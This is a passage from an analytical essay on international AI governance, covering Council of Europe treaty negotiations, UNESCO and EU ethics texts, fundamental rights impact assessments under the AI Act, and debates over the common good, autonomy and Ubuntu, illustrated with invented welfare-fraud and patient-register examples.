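The committee did not keep to Schneider's safeguards, which would have answered much of this. In June 2023 Euractiv reported, in *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down*, that the committee planned four or five informal drafting meetings and expected only one full session before adoption. Hoxtell found that the drafting group's documents were classified, which kept observers from consulting their own members, and that observers had little time to comment on the drafts they did receive. Some had to repeat their written comments aloud in full sessions to be sure anyone had noticed them.

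They still helped to secure a requirement that countries assess the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, as well as a passage on environmental assessment in the explanatory report published with the treaty. They also wanted clear duties for early research, but governments resisted. The compromise refers to the whole life cycle of an AI system but lets each country decide what to do about the research stage.

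The argument about candour has some merit, since delegates who fear press coverage may repeat official positions instead of looking for a solution. But secrecy made it harder for voters to find out which governments wanted to keep companies out of the treaty. UNESCO managed to negotiate with 49 observers present and then named the states behind many objections, although governments had less to lose there because the text was not binding.

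### Whether to cover companies

The hardest question was whether the treaty should apply to private companies. Under an opt-out model, a country would have to apply the treaty to companies unless it declared an exemption. Under an opt-in model, the treaty would cover only public bodies unless a country chose to extend it to companies. In its June 2023 article, Euractiv quoted an American opt-in proposal and observed that it would spare governments the embarrassment of publicly exempting their companies.

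The European Commission wanted the opt-out model and argued that a treaty that didn't cover companies would do little about AI's effects on society. The United States said from the start that it could accept binding rules only for public uses of AI and for companies acting on the state's behalf. Congress had passed no general law on AI, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. Britain, Canada and Japan supported the American position. Each side was asking for roughly what it already had or was about to have at home, so neither was offering to do much new.

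Critics thought an opt-in would leave out the main source of danger. Caunes argued that most risks to human rights and democracy come from how the private sector designs and uses AI. In January 2024 a civil society coalition called on negotiators to cover the public and private sectors equally (ECNL, *Open letter to COE AI Convention negotiators*, 2024). Companies were fairly relaxed. Their attendance fell sharply after a new draft came out in July 2023, and by then they expected the treaty to create no direct duties for them.

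Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in model won. This is slightly too strong. The declarations collected in Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* show that a country has to address the risks from private companies in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It can choose between applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them and taking "other appropriate measures", and it has to declare its choice. Three parties had done so in the entries listed there:

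| Party | How it covers companies |
|---|---|
| Norway | Applies the treaty's principles and obligations to them |
| European Union | Applies them through the AI Act, with other EU law where relevant |
| Ukraine | Will take "other appropriate measures", which it does not specify |

Suppose a private employer uses software that rejects job applicants without giving reasons. A Norwegian applicant could argue that the treaty's principles cover the employer. A Ukrainian applicant would first have to find out which measures Ukraine's government considers appropriate, and might find that none covers hiring. Someone who reads only the treaty can't tell how well it protects people in a particular country from companies.

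### National security

The two sides switched roles on national security, which the United States wanted the treaty to cover and the European Union did not. American officials reasoned that governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, could not join if they had to accept limits on their security services. They also thought that countries that respect human rights should not exempt themselves. EU governments had just insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty.

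The Americans eventually gave way, and the treaty excludes national security. Critics warned that governments could use the exemption to cover almost any abuse. Civil society persuaded the drafters to add that states are understood to conduct national security activities in line with international law, including human rights law. Critics can quote this provision, but they can't use the treaty's procedures to check whether a government is living up to it, because the activities remain outside the treaty.

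### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

Negotiators made most of these concessions to attract more countries. Germany, France and Spain were among the EU members that preferred a modest treaty with many parties to an ambitious one with few. They risked little because the AI Act would bind them regardless of the treaty's terms.

Ten parties, including the United States, Britain and the EU, signed the treaty on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. Albania's signature in June 2026 brought the total to 21, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Five of the signatories are outside Europe: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

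Signing only shows that a government intends to join. The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. So far only the EU has done so, on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe announced. The treaty needs at least four more ratifications, and because the EU is not a member state, at least three of them must come from member states.

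The strategy has therefore produced more signatures than commitments. The main weakness is the United States, which shaped the rules on companies but has not ratified the treaty. President Trump has also rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, which was consistent with the treaty's coverage of public bodies and companies acting for them. If other countries ratify and the United States does not, they will have accepted a weaker treaty to accommodate a country that never joined. The concession could still be worthwhile if it persuades Britain, Canada and Japan to join, since they had also asked for it.

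### The Paris and New Delhi declarations

Governments can agree on a summit declaration much faster than on a treaty, because a declaration doesn't need approval from any parliament. The summit also puts public pressure on them to sign. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries and organisations, including China, India and the EU, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign.

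Britain objected mainly that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and included too little on national security. The American objection was broader. Vice President JD Vance used his speech at the summit to warn against excessive regulation and ideological bias in AI. The words "inclusive" and "sustainable" in the title probably added to American resistance, because the Trump administration was then dismantling federal programmes on diversity and climate. Hoxtell cites the summit as an example of how large AI powers seeking technological leadership can crowd out other states and civil society.

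A year later, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration, and this time the United States and Britain joined China in signing. The declaration was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, and its initiatives were voluntary. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still sign because the declaration did not commit it to any common rules.

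Unlike UNESCO, summit hosts don't usually publish a record of amendments. Outsiders can compare who signed in Paris and New Delhi, but they can't tell which words, if any, the Indian hosts gave up to bring the United States back.

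## Turning human rights from words into procedures

Drafters of AI principles often start from human rights because governments have already agreed on them. Two people can support a treaty against torture for different reasons, one because torture causes suffering and the other because it treats a person as a mere tool. The philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled a UNESCO discussion in the 1940s at which supporters of opposing ideologies said they agreed about the rights as long as nobody asked them why. A group with nine months to write guidelines likewise has good reason to agree on rights without debating their justification.

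The High-Level Expert Group on AI gave a more commercial reason for building on fundamental rights in its December 2018 draft. It argued that the EU had applied these rights by consensus for decades, so they would give "users, investors and innovators" a clearer idea of what to expect from regulation. The group also cited the 1997 Oviedo Convention, in which Council of Europe members based rules for biology and medicine on human rights.

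People who agree on a list of rights can still argue over what belongs on it and what happens when a right conflicts with a local custom. UNESCO's member states argued about both in 2021, and about whether ethics may add anything to human rights law.

### What UNESCO's members disputed

Some states would accept as rights only those in the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. According to UNESCO's rapporteur, delegates therefore removed the word "right" from the draft's passages on access to information and on being informed about algorithmic processing. They kept privacy as a right, although Britain and Singapore preferred the Declaration's wording, which protects people from "arbitrary interference" with their privacy.

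Removing the word weakened what people could demand. Suppose software cuts a tenant's housing benefit and the housing office doesn't tell her that software was involved. The office wrongs her if she has a right to know, but it has merely followed a poor practice if the text only recommends telling people. The British and Singaporean wording would also have been narrower than a plain right to privacy, because an office that searched her bank records under a clear law could say that the search was not arbitrary.

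The change weakened access to information less than it weakened people's ability to find out whether an algorithm has processed their data. The Universal Declaration already includes the freedom to seek and receive information, but it doesn't mention algorithms.

The dispute about custom concerned a paragraph balancing social diversity against human rights. Iran and Russia wanted to delete its reference to the "precedence of human rights", and Russia also wanted to delete "local customs and religious traditions". The other delegates kept both phrases. A lending app might operate in a region where custom expects a married woman to ask her husband before borrowing. A developer who puts human rights first would let her apply alone, while one who puts custom first would add a box for her husband's signature. The paragraph supports letting her apply alone, but it doesn't help developers decide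 whether a custom violates a right in less obvious cases.

Governments still emphasise different halves of this compromise. At UNESCO's AI ethics forum in Riyadh in September 2026, the head of the Saudi data authority called for common principles, with policies tailored to each country's priorities and "cultural contexts" (Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance*, 2026). Few people would object to tailoring as such, but it becomes a problem when a government uses it to remove a right.

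Some states wanted the preamble to specify that ethical values supplement existing law but neither replace nor shape it. They worried that people might come to see human rights as unfit for AI and replace them with ethics. A company accused of discrimination could then point to its ethics board instead of answering in court. The chair of the expert group assured delegates that nobody intended to replace law. The delegates settled on soft wording in which human rights law is the most important source and ethics is guidance for fast-moving technology.

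Delegates also disagreed about whether ethical standards should be "on the basis of" international law, and chose "in full respect of" instead. Under this wording, standards must not contradict international law but don't have to derive from it, so drafters can ask for things the law doesn't yet require, such as chatbots that identify themselves as machines. Russia recorded a reservation because it thought the whole paragraph premature.

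The EU's experts were less careful about whether rights or ethics came first. Their draft called fundamental rights the "bedrock" of ethical principles, but also called ethics "the foundation for, as well as a complement to, fundamental rights". They may have meant that ethics explains why people have rights, and that those rights then limit which principles a text on AI can adopt. This is coherent, but explaining why people have rights requires the moral theory that drafters had hoped to avoid.

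Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, an advice note for EU-funded researchers, draws a more useful distinction between ethics assessments and rights assessments. The first test whether a system fits the values of the groups among whom people will use it, while the second test whether it respects the rights and freedoms of each affected person. One of Mantelero's examples is a robot companion for schoolchildren. A town might be happy with the religious values it suggests, but a family of another faith would still have a right to freedom of religion.

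### From dignity to a checklist

The EU draft's example of how to apply a right went from dignity to autonomy and then to informed consent. The group later added two more steps, the seven requirements of the 2019 guidelines and the questions in *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (High-Level Expert Group on AI, 2020). Someone has to make a judgement at every step:

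| Step | What the text supplies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Right: dignity | Every human being has inherent worth | Which treatment violates it |
| Principle: autonomy | People should be free to make choices about their own lives | When to protect people from their own choices |
| Value: informed consent | People need enough information to decide about an AI system | How much is enough |
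| Requirement: human agency and oversight | AI should allow informed decisions, under proper oversight | Which decisions need a human |
| Question in ALTAI | Do people know that a decision came from an algorithm? | What to do if they don't, or if they object |

The group admitted that the order does not always hold, because values often come before rights or principles. Even the first step is open to dispute. In 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld a town's ban on "dwarf-throwing", a nightclub entertainment, ruling that the practice violated human dignity. The man being thrown had fought the ban to keep his job. The court limited his choices in the name of dignity, which the EU's experts used to justify leaving people free to choose.

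Consent had nearly disappeared by the last step. In the draft, the principle of autonomy gave users the right to decide whether to be subject to AI decision-making, to know when they were dealing with AI, to opt out and to withdraw. ALTAI asks whether people know that they are dealing with AI and whether the system could manipulate them, foster addiction or make them rely on it too much. The only question that mentions consent is in the section on data, and it is about whether the organisation has implemented the right to withdraw it. ALTAI doesn't ask whether people agreed to let AI influence a decision about them.

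Consent shouldn't be required everywhere. A tax office, for example, can't let people opt out of checks on their returns. But a patient can reasonably refuse an automated diagnosis, and a hospital could complete the whole checklist without giving her that choice. A patient who knows about the software but can't refuse it has only part of what the draft meant by autonomy.

The group wanted organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before starting the checklist. It offered sample questions on discrimination, children's rights, personal data, and freedom of expression and assembly. None of the questions is about dignity, although the group's own example began with that right.

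The checklist is easy to pass because most questions are about whether a measure exists rather than whether it works. An organisation can answer yes to "Did you take measures to minimise the risk of addiction?" after adding a reminder, even if every user ignores it. A few questions are harder to satisfy, such as whether the organisation continuously surveys users about whether they understand the system's decisions. Organisations assess themselves and may pick the questions that seem relevant, and the experts give no guarantee about the result.

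### Who uses which procedure

ALTAI is one of several procedures that grew out of these texts. They differ mostly in who carries them out and whether anyone has to:

| Procedure | User | Subject of the assessment | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTAI, 2020 | Developers and organisations using AI | One AI system | No |
| UNESCO readiness assessment, 2023 | Governments | A country's laws, skills, institutions and infrastructure | No |
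| UNESCO ethical impact assessment, 2023 | Mainly public bodies buying AI | One AI system | No |
| HUDERIA, 2024 | Public bodies and companies | One AI system and its setting | No |
| EU fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies and some companies | One high-risk system in use | From 2 December 2027 |

A government uses the readiness assessment to find out what it lacks, such as a data protection law or trained officials, before it can apply the UNESCO Recommendation. UNESCO designed the ethical impact assessment for a later stage, when a ministry wants to buy a particular system and needs to check it against the Recommendation's principles.

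Russia wanted both tools to be available only "upon request", and wanted "Ethical Impact Assessment" in lower case. In lower case, the phrase could cover any method a country chooses, while capitals suggest a single method written by UNESCO. UNESCO's staff answered that the organisation's role was to offer practical tools and that it had often done so for earlier texts.

UNESCO has reported readiness assessments under way or finished in more than 50 countries. This is wide uptake for a voluntary tool, but a government can assess itself without changing any AI system. According to the High-Level Expert Group on AI's web page, more than 350 stakeholders took part in the ALTAI pilot, and the group also interviewed 50 selected companies. Those figures show interest in testing a draft, not use of the finished list.

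HUDERIA is the Council of Europe's method for assessing the risks AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The committee that negotiated the Council's AI treaty adopted the method in November 2024. Assessors first look at a system's purpose and setting to decide how closely to examine it. They consult people it may affect, then estimate how likely and how serious each harm is, including how many people it would reach and whether it could be reversed. They then plan what to do, preferring to avoid a harm rather than reduce it or compensate for it afterwards. The treaty requires its parties to assess these risks, but they may use another method.

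### The EU's compulsory assessment

Only the EU's AI Act makes such an assessment compulsory. The duty, set out in *Article 27* (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. It covers only high-risk systems and exempts those that run critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply. Most private employers therefore don't have to do one, even if they use high-risk software to choose whom to hire.

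Before first using a system, the organisation must describe how it will use the system, how often and for how long, which groups of people the system may affect, and how it could harm them. It must also explain who will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products, but Article 27 doesn't require the authority's approval.

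The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026 but has been postponed to 2 December 2027. CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* (2026) reports that the amendment postponing it entered into force on 27 July 2026. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for the Act's high-risk obligations on AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

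Some companies and industry groups wanted to abolish the assessment, according to *AI Omnibus*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. Lawmakers kept it but made it easier to reuse earlier paperwork. Under the wording published by the Council of the EU (2026), an organisation may refer to or copy relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment, which European privacy law already requires for risky uses of personal data.

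EDRi worries that this could become a shortcut and reduce the assessment to data protection. ECNL is less worried because it had recommended cross-references itself and organisations must still assess the other rights. Both still see the danger. A data protection assessment might cover how a welfare office stores bank statements but not whether a child will go hungry if payments stop.

The form that organisations fill in could reduce this risk. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (16 November 2026) invites public comments until 15 January 2027 and calls for volunteers to test the form on their own systems. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) helped write the form. Riehle's *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes an earlier FRA study that drew on interviews with developers,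 sellers and users of AI in several fields, including social benefits.

Others produced guidance without waiting for the official form. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) set out what a template should contain. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, takes public authorities through five phases. AlgorithmWatch and Michele Loi, who had criticised the EU's draft guidelines in 2019, contributed heavily to the guide's questionnaire.

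Organisations don't have to talk to the people affected. The preprint *Proposing PaFRIA* points out that the Act suggests involving them only in a recital, an introductory passage that creates no duty. The preprint proposes a participatory version of the assessment to fill this gap.

Averaging the risks to different rights can hide a serious one. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method for EU-funded researchers that rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numbers or averaging. If an assessor instead scored a system from 1 to 4, and gave it 1 for privacy, free expression and children's rights but 4 for discrimination, the average would be 1.75, which looks harmless even though the system discriminates badly. Keeping the rights separate prevents this, but assessors still have to decide what counts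 as severe. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a free tool from APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority, also assesses each right separately, using four risk indicators for each.

The method for researchers covers cases that the AI Act leaves out. The Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

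### A fraud-ranking tool

Take an invented city welfare office with 20,000 claimants, 400 of whom are cheating. Its staff can investigate 1,000 people a year, so the office buys a tool that ranks claims by how suspicious they look, and investigates the top 1,000:

| | Single parents | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Cheating | 160 | 240 |
| Investigated | 500 | 500 |
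| Caught cheating | 100 | 100 |
| Honest people investigated | 400 of 3,840 (10.4%) | 400 of 15,760 (2.5%) |

Choosing 1,000 people at random would catch about 20 cheats, so the tool is ten times as good as random selection at finding fraud. The office now works through ALTAI.

The checklist's questions on accuracy are helpful. The tool wrongly flags 800 people and misses 200 cheats, which makes it 95% accurate. A tool that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate but useless. In a footnote, the High-Level Expert Group on AI warns that accuracy may be the wrong measure and suggests monitoring false positives, the people a system wrongly flags. An office that follows this advice will see that it is about to investigate 800 honest people.

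To answer the questions on fairness, the office has to choose a definition of fairness, consider others, consult affected communities and measure the result. The tool is fair by one common definition, because a flagged single parent is exactly as likely to be cheating as any other flagged claimant, at one in five. It is unfair by another, because an honest single parent is about four times as likely to be investigated as other honest claimants. Working through the checklist reveals both facts, but the office has to decide which matters more.

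An assessor also has to decide whether single parents count as a group. The sample question on discrimination lists grounds such as sex, birth, disability and age, but the list is explicitly incomplete. The assessor could add single parenthood, or test for sex discrimination instead, because most single parents are women. An assessor who did neither could miss discrimination against single parents even while answering every question honestly.

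The group's introduction to the topic says that people affected by a decision should understand it well enough to contest it. But the question that follows is whether the organisation explained the decisions "to the users", and the users of this tool are the office's own staff. The office can therefore train its investigators and answer yes without telling claimants why it picked them.

On oversight, the office can report that an investigator reads every file before anyone loses money. The group also asks about training and about procedures to stop staff relying too much on the tool, but it does not suggest how often investigators should disagree with it. If they never disagree, either the tool is very good or they have stopped checking, and the office would need to examine a sample of files to find out which.

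The biggest judgement is whether catching 180 more cheats than random checks would justify concentrating investigations on honest single parents. Neither ALTAI nor Article 27 sets a threshold for this. From December 2027, a real office with such a tool would almost certainly need to carry out the EU assessment. The high-risk rules can exempt a ranking that merely prepares a human decision, but not if the system profiles individuals. The office would have to set up a way to complain and, if it recognised the risk to single parents, name them as an affected group. It could still use the tool after notifying the authority.

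### Harm without an individual victim

Critics object that rights are a poor basis for dealing with harms that many people share, because rights usually belong to individuals. Suppose an AI company's data centres slightly lower a region's water table, or automated accounts make a million voters a little less sure what to believe. No single resident or voter could easily show a violation of their rights, although the total harm might be large.

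ALTAI partly supports the objection. Its sample rights questions don't mention the environment. It covers energy use, carbon emissions, jobs and effects on society at large under a separate requirement on societal and environmental well-being. The EU assessment also starts from the people and groups that a particular use may affect, so the welfare office would have little reason to consider how much electricity its software uses.

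Defenders of a rights basis reply that rights cover more than critics assume. Article 1 of the AI Act, which Mantelero quotes, lists democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection among fundamental rights. The right to development belongs to peoples as well as individuals. Defenders add that environmental damage often violates ordinary rights, for instance when a family's well runs dry. FRA's *Companies must live up to their human rights, climate and environmental responsibilities* (2026) argues that businesses can't protect human rights without addressing their effects on the environment, and reports that many still handle the two separately or ignore them.

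In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life by doing too little about climate change. The court accepted a complaint from an association of older women but rejected those of four individual members, because climate change had not affected them severely enough as individuals. It could address a shared harm under human rights law, but only because it let the association complain on its members' behalf. Impact assessments could likewise let associations raise harms that no individual can prove.

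The fraud tool could cause a shared harm too. If people hear that the office investigates four honest claimants for every cheat it catches, some may stop claiming money they need. An assessor who studied only current claimants would miss them. ALTAI does include a question about "indirectly affected stakeholders" under societal well-being, and an assessor who took it seriously could look for eligible people who never apply.

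## The common good and individual autonomy

The High-Level Expert Group on AI said in its December 2018 draft that it had "no set way" to resolve conflicts between an individual's point of view and society's. Earlier in the draft, the group had described ethics as protecting individual rights and freedoms "while maximizing wellbeing and the common good", which suggests that both are always possible. A city that could send ambulances faster by tracking every phone would have to choose between individual freedom and the common good, because some residents would want to switch the tracking off.

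How often the two values conflict depends on what people mean by them. In AI ethics texts, "common good" has at least three meanings and "autonomy" has two.

### Three meanings of the common good

On the simplest view, the common good is the total of everyone's welfare. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, wrote in 1789 that a community's interest is "the sum of the interests of the several members who compose it".

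A second meaning covers goods that people share, such as clean air, honest courts and public health. When most people in a town get vaccinated, even those who refuse are safer, and nobody can divide that safety into portions. The third meaning covers goods that exist only in relationships, such as friendship, which two friends can't split between them and neither could have alone.

A village might buy robots to look after its elderly residents, who used to rely on visits from neighbours. Someone who adds up each person's welfare might conclude that the robots are an improvement, because the residents fall less often and the neighbours have more free time. Someone interested in shared goods might notice that the local clinic has fewer emergencies, which helps people who have no robot. But if the visits were good in themselves, the village has lost something, whether or not anyone complains.

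Van Norren (2022), in *The ethics of artificial intelligence, UNESCO and the African Ubuntu perspective*, gives a reason of this third kind for expecting AI in elderly care to be more controversial in Africa than elsewhere. Caring for old people builds the carer's moral character, so a machine that takes over the work also takes away the chance to become a better person. But Van Norren sees a use for AI that helps families and communities provide the care themselves.

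### Two meanings of autonomy

In one sense, a person has autonomy if nobody interferes with their choices. In another, autonomy is an ability that people develop with help from others, including parents, teachers and doctors. When a patient signs a consent form she can't read, nobody is interfering with her choice, but she has little ability to make an informed one.

The EU's experts used both senses, writing that individual freedom rules out state intrusion and also requires governments and other organisations to step in so that individuals and minorities have equal opportunities. The two senses can conflict. For example, a school that bans AI tools for a term restricts its pupils' choices to make them better at thinking for themselves.

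UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), a background paper for its Ad Hoc Expert Group, added to the confusion over "autonomy" by treating it as another name for human control of machines. When a pilot can override the autopilot, a human controls the machine, but the passengers have no more choice than before. The paper distinguished four senses of "responsibility" but did not do the same for autonomy.

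Most of the main texts use several meanings at once:

| Text | Common good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| EU draft, 2018 | Total well-being; shared goods such as democracy and cheap public services | Freedom from coercion; help in gaining real opportunities |
| EU guidelines, 2019 | Shared goods, including the environment and the interests of future generations | Freedom from manipulation; systems that build up people's skills |
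| Montreal Declaration, 2018 | Total well-being; shared goods; bonds between people and between generations | Freedom from imposed lifestyles; more control over one's own life |
| OECD Recommendation, 2019 | Well-being; shared goods such as a healthy environment | Named but not explained |
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | All three meanings | Freedom to decide; enough knowledge to decide well |

The relational meaning is clearest in the Montreal Declaration, which gained a principle of solidarity after its workshops, and in the UNESCO Recommendation.

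Wording that can be read in several ways lets more people agree to a text, but it can hide a conflict inside a single sentence. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (adopted in 2021, published in 2022) states that AI should improve people's quality of life and that "individuals or groups" should be free to define what that means. A religious community might define a good life as one without screens, while a teenager in it wants an AI tutor. Both have the right to their own definition as long as they respect human rights, but the Recommendation doesn't settle whose definition the local school should follow.

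### Five traditions

Liberal philosophers usually put the individual first. John Rawls wrote in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that each person has an inviolability that "even the welfare of society as a whole" cannot override. On this view, a hospital can't use a patient against her will just because several others would gain. Liberals accept some limits, such as quarantine, when one person's freedom endangers others. They also disagree about what counts as interference. A clerk who reads a patient's file out of curiosity clearly interferes with her, but it is less clear whether software does when it learns a pattern from her file and 900,000 others and no human looks at her file.

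People who want to maximise welfare point out that the patients who would gain are individuals too. A woman who dies because a model had too little data never takes part in the dispute about consent, because nobody knows who she is. Rawls objected that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". It may be sensible to accept pain at the dentist for the sake of your own teeth, but imposing pain on one person for the sake of another's teeth is different. Many utilitarians reply that they can protect individuals by counting indirect effects. For example, everyone's health suffers if patients stop telling their doctors the truth because they fear where their records will go. But counting these effects protects individuals only when the effects are large enough to outweigh the gains from overriding consent.

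Catholic teaching defines the common good differently. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council described it as the social conditions that let groups and their members reach fulfilment more fully and easily. This definition is close to the idea of shared goods, and under it a government that oppresses a community's members cannot claim to serve their common good. The Vatican applied this tradition to AI in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note of January 2025 that describes human intelligence as something people exercise in relationships.

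*Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), a papal letter on AI, includes a section called "Building for the common good". Universitas' *Excerpts from Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, Magnifica Humanitas* lists the letter's founding principles as human dignity, the common good, subsidiarity and solidarity. Subsidiarity means that a larger body shouldn't take over decisions that a smaller one can make well, so it limits how much a state can centralise in the name of the common good. *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (USCCB, 2026), a report from the US bishops' conference, quotes the letter's conviction that a full human life "finds its truth in relationship".

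Ubuntu is an ethical tradition of southern Africa, often summed up as "a person is a person through other persons". In *The ethics of artificial intelligence through the lens of Ubuntu*, van Norren (2020) explains that individuality exists in Ubuntu, but not apart from the community, the natural world and the spiritual world. Ubuntu favours consensus over majority rule, and openness within the group over individual privacy. In a later article, van Norren adds that Ubuntu also calls for stronger protection of group privacy. For example, a family might expect to hear about a cousin's diagnosis but be outraged if a foreign drug company heard about it.

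Other writers in the same tradition give individuals more control, so believing that people become themselves through others doesn't require giving the group the final say. In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) propose replacing the principle of "respect for autonomy" with "respect for persons", which covers both people's choices and their ties to a community. But they still defend informed consent, object to companies collecting personal data from the internet without it, and want people to be able to remove their data from any AI model.

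Chinese texts on AI often put harmony first. Amugongo and colleagues describe the Confucian tradition as ranking social harmony and collective duty above individual autonomy. In June 2019, an expert committee set up by the Chinese government issued principles that began with "harmony and friendliness" but also included people's rights to know how their data is used, to choose, and to withdraw permission. As written, these principles are hard to distinguish from European ones.

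Harmony can mean that people freely agree or that nobody dares to disagree. Chinese internet users have long joked that a deleted post has been "harmonised". A drafter who wants the first meaning also has to protect dissent.

### How Ubuntu entered the UNESCO text

UNESCO's experts drew on several of these traditions for one of the values in the Recommendation. They introduced it in UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), written that spring, and the wording changed twice before adoption:

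| | May 2020 | September 2020 | November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the value | Living in harmony | Living in harmony and peace | Living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies |
| The "greater whole" to which everyone belongs | Is "diminished when others are diminished" | The same | "Thrives when all its constituent parts are enabled to thrive" |
| Goal | A future for the common good | The benefit of all | The benefit of all, consistent with human rights |
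| What people should seek | Not specified | Consensus with others and harmony with nature | Care for others and for nature |
| What AI must not undermine | Safety | Safety | Freedom, autonomous decision-making and safety |

Most of the changes after September favour the individual. Consensus can pressure a lone objector to give in, while care for others doesn't require anyone to agree. Two smaller edits also favour the individual. In September, UNESCO's experts wanted privacy protected "both at the personal and collective level" and hoped that AI would bring "shared benefits". The adopted text omits collective privacy and refers to "individual and shared benefits". Without the reference to collective privacy, a community has less to cite if a company draws embarrassing conclusions about it from data that names nobody.

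Replacing "diminished" with "thrives" is harder to classify because the older wording gave individuals some protection. If harm to one person diminishes everyone, a majority can't simply justify a minority's losses by pointing to its own gains. "Thrives" sounds more positive, but it describes a goal and gives less reason to object when someone loses out.

The records don't show who asked to remove "harmony". During the 2021 negotiations, Britain asked for the paragraph's source. In reply, the rapporteur's report for UNESCO names Ubuntu as the inspiration and cites the African philosophers Moeketsi Letseka, John Mbiti and Mogobe Ramose. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, one of the experts who drafted the text, has since written that the paragraph also draws on Buddhism and Taoism.

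Britain had a point, because the paragraph calls for "an organic, immediate, uncalculated bond of solidarity", which is odd language for a policy document. A reader who knew that the phrase came from Ubuntu could look up what Ubuntu implies about privacy or dissent, but the adopted text doesn't mention Ubuntu, so most readers won't know its source. The adopted text also leaves out the Harmonious AI Principles, a Chinese text that the experts had cited in both 2020 drafts. They aren't even in the annex to which delegates moved the names of other texts.

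### Few African policies use Ubuntu

Including Ubuntu was partly a response to the complaint that AI ethics is too Western. In *Ethics of AI in Africa*, Yilma (2025) tests whether African governments use it. The study covers the five national AI strategies available in English, from Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda, along with plans for the whole continent. None of the five names Ubuntu, and Yilma finds traces of it only in Benin's, which lists people, the planet, peace and solidarity among its key concepts.

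Even that case is doubtful, because Benin's drafters may have copied the start of their list from the United Nations' 2030 development agenda. The list and the agenda's headings both begin with people, the planet, prosperity and peace.

Yilma concludes that Ubuntu is too vague to guide AI developers and too regional to represent Africa. South Africa mentioned Ubuntu in its interim constitution of 1993 but left it out of the permanent one. It also led work on a continental AI plan in which Yilma finds no trace of the idea. In Yilma's view, UNESCO "co-opted" an ethic that has little influence on the continent today.

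The strategies are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Governments write them largely to attract investment, and they borrow heavily from policies written elsewhere. The drafters in Mauritius used the policies of rich Western countries as a benchmark, and Egypt's charter on responsible AI highlights that Egypt was the first country in Africa or the Arab world to adhere to the OECD's principles. If these governments copied their policies, their silence about Ubuntu doesn't show that their citizens reject it. In 2021 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, a body of the African Union, did call on states to take Ubuntu and other African values seriously when making rules for AI.

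Ubuntu is sometimes specific enough to decide a case. Several South African judges relied on it in 1995 when the Constitutional Court abolished the death penalty. But they had a specific question, lawyers arguing both sides, and the power to make their answer binding, none of which a developer has when reading that humans are interconnected.

### A register of a million patients

The following figures are invented. A region of one million people wants to train software to spot kidney disease early from medical records. If it asks for consent first, 200,000 people join, and the software finds 60 of every 100 cases. If it enrols everyone by default and lets them leave, 950,000 stay, and the software finds 85 of every 100. But 50,000 of those who stay would have refused if asked.

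Both methods get some people's wishes wrong. If the 50,000 who leave would also have refused, 100,000 people object in all. In that case, asking first leaves out 700,000 people who don't object but never returned the form.

Someone maximising welfare would weigh 25 extra early diagnoses against 50,000 unwilling participants, assuming that the region has only those 100 cases. Default enrolment is better if, on average, an early diagnosis does more than 2,000 times as much good as an unwilling enrolment does harm (50,000 divided by 25). With 1,000 cases, the threshold falls to 200. Nobody knows the true ratio, and an average can hide large differences between people. Most objectors may never think about the register again, while one is terrified because her violent former husband works for the health authority.

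Someone who understands autonomy as non-interference will prefer to ask people before enrolling them, whatever the ratio. Defenders of default enrolment can answer that everyone was free to leave, but this answer applies only to people who knew about the register and how to leave it.

Neither method is clearly better for autonomy in the sense of an ability. Kidney failure ties people to a dialysis machine several times a week, so finding cases early leaves them more able to run their own lives. But people won't get better at making decisions about their data if the region makes those decisions for them.

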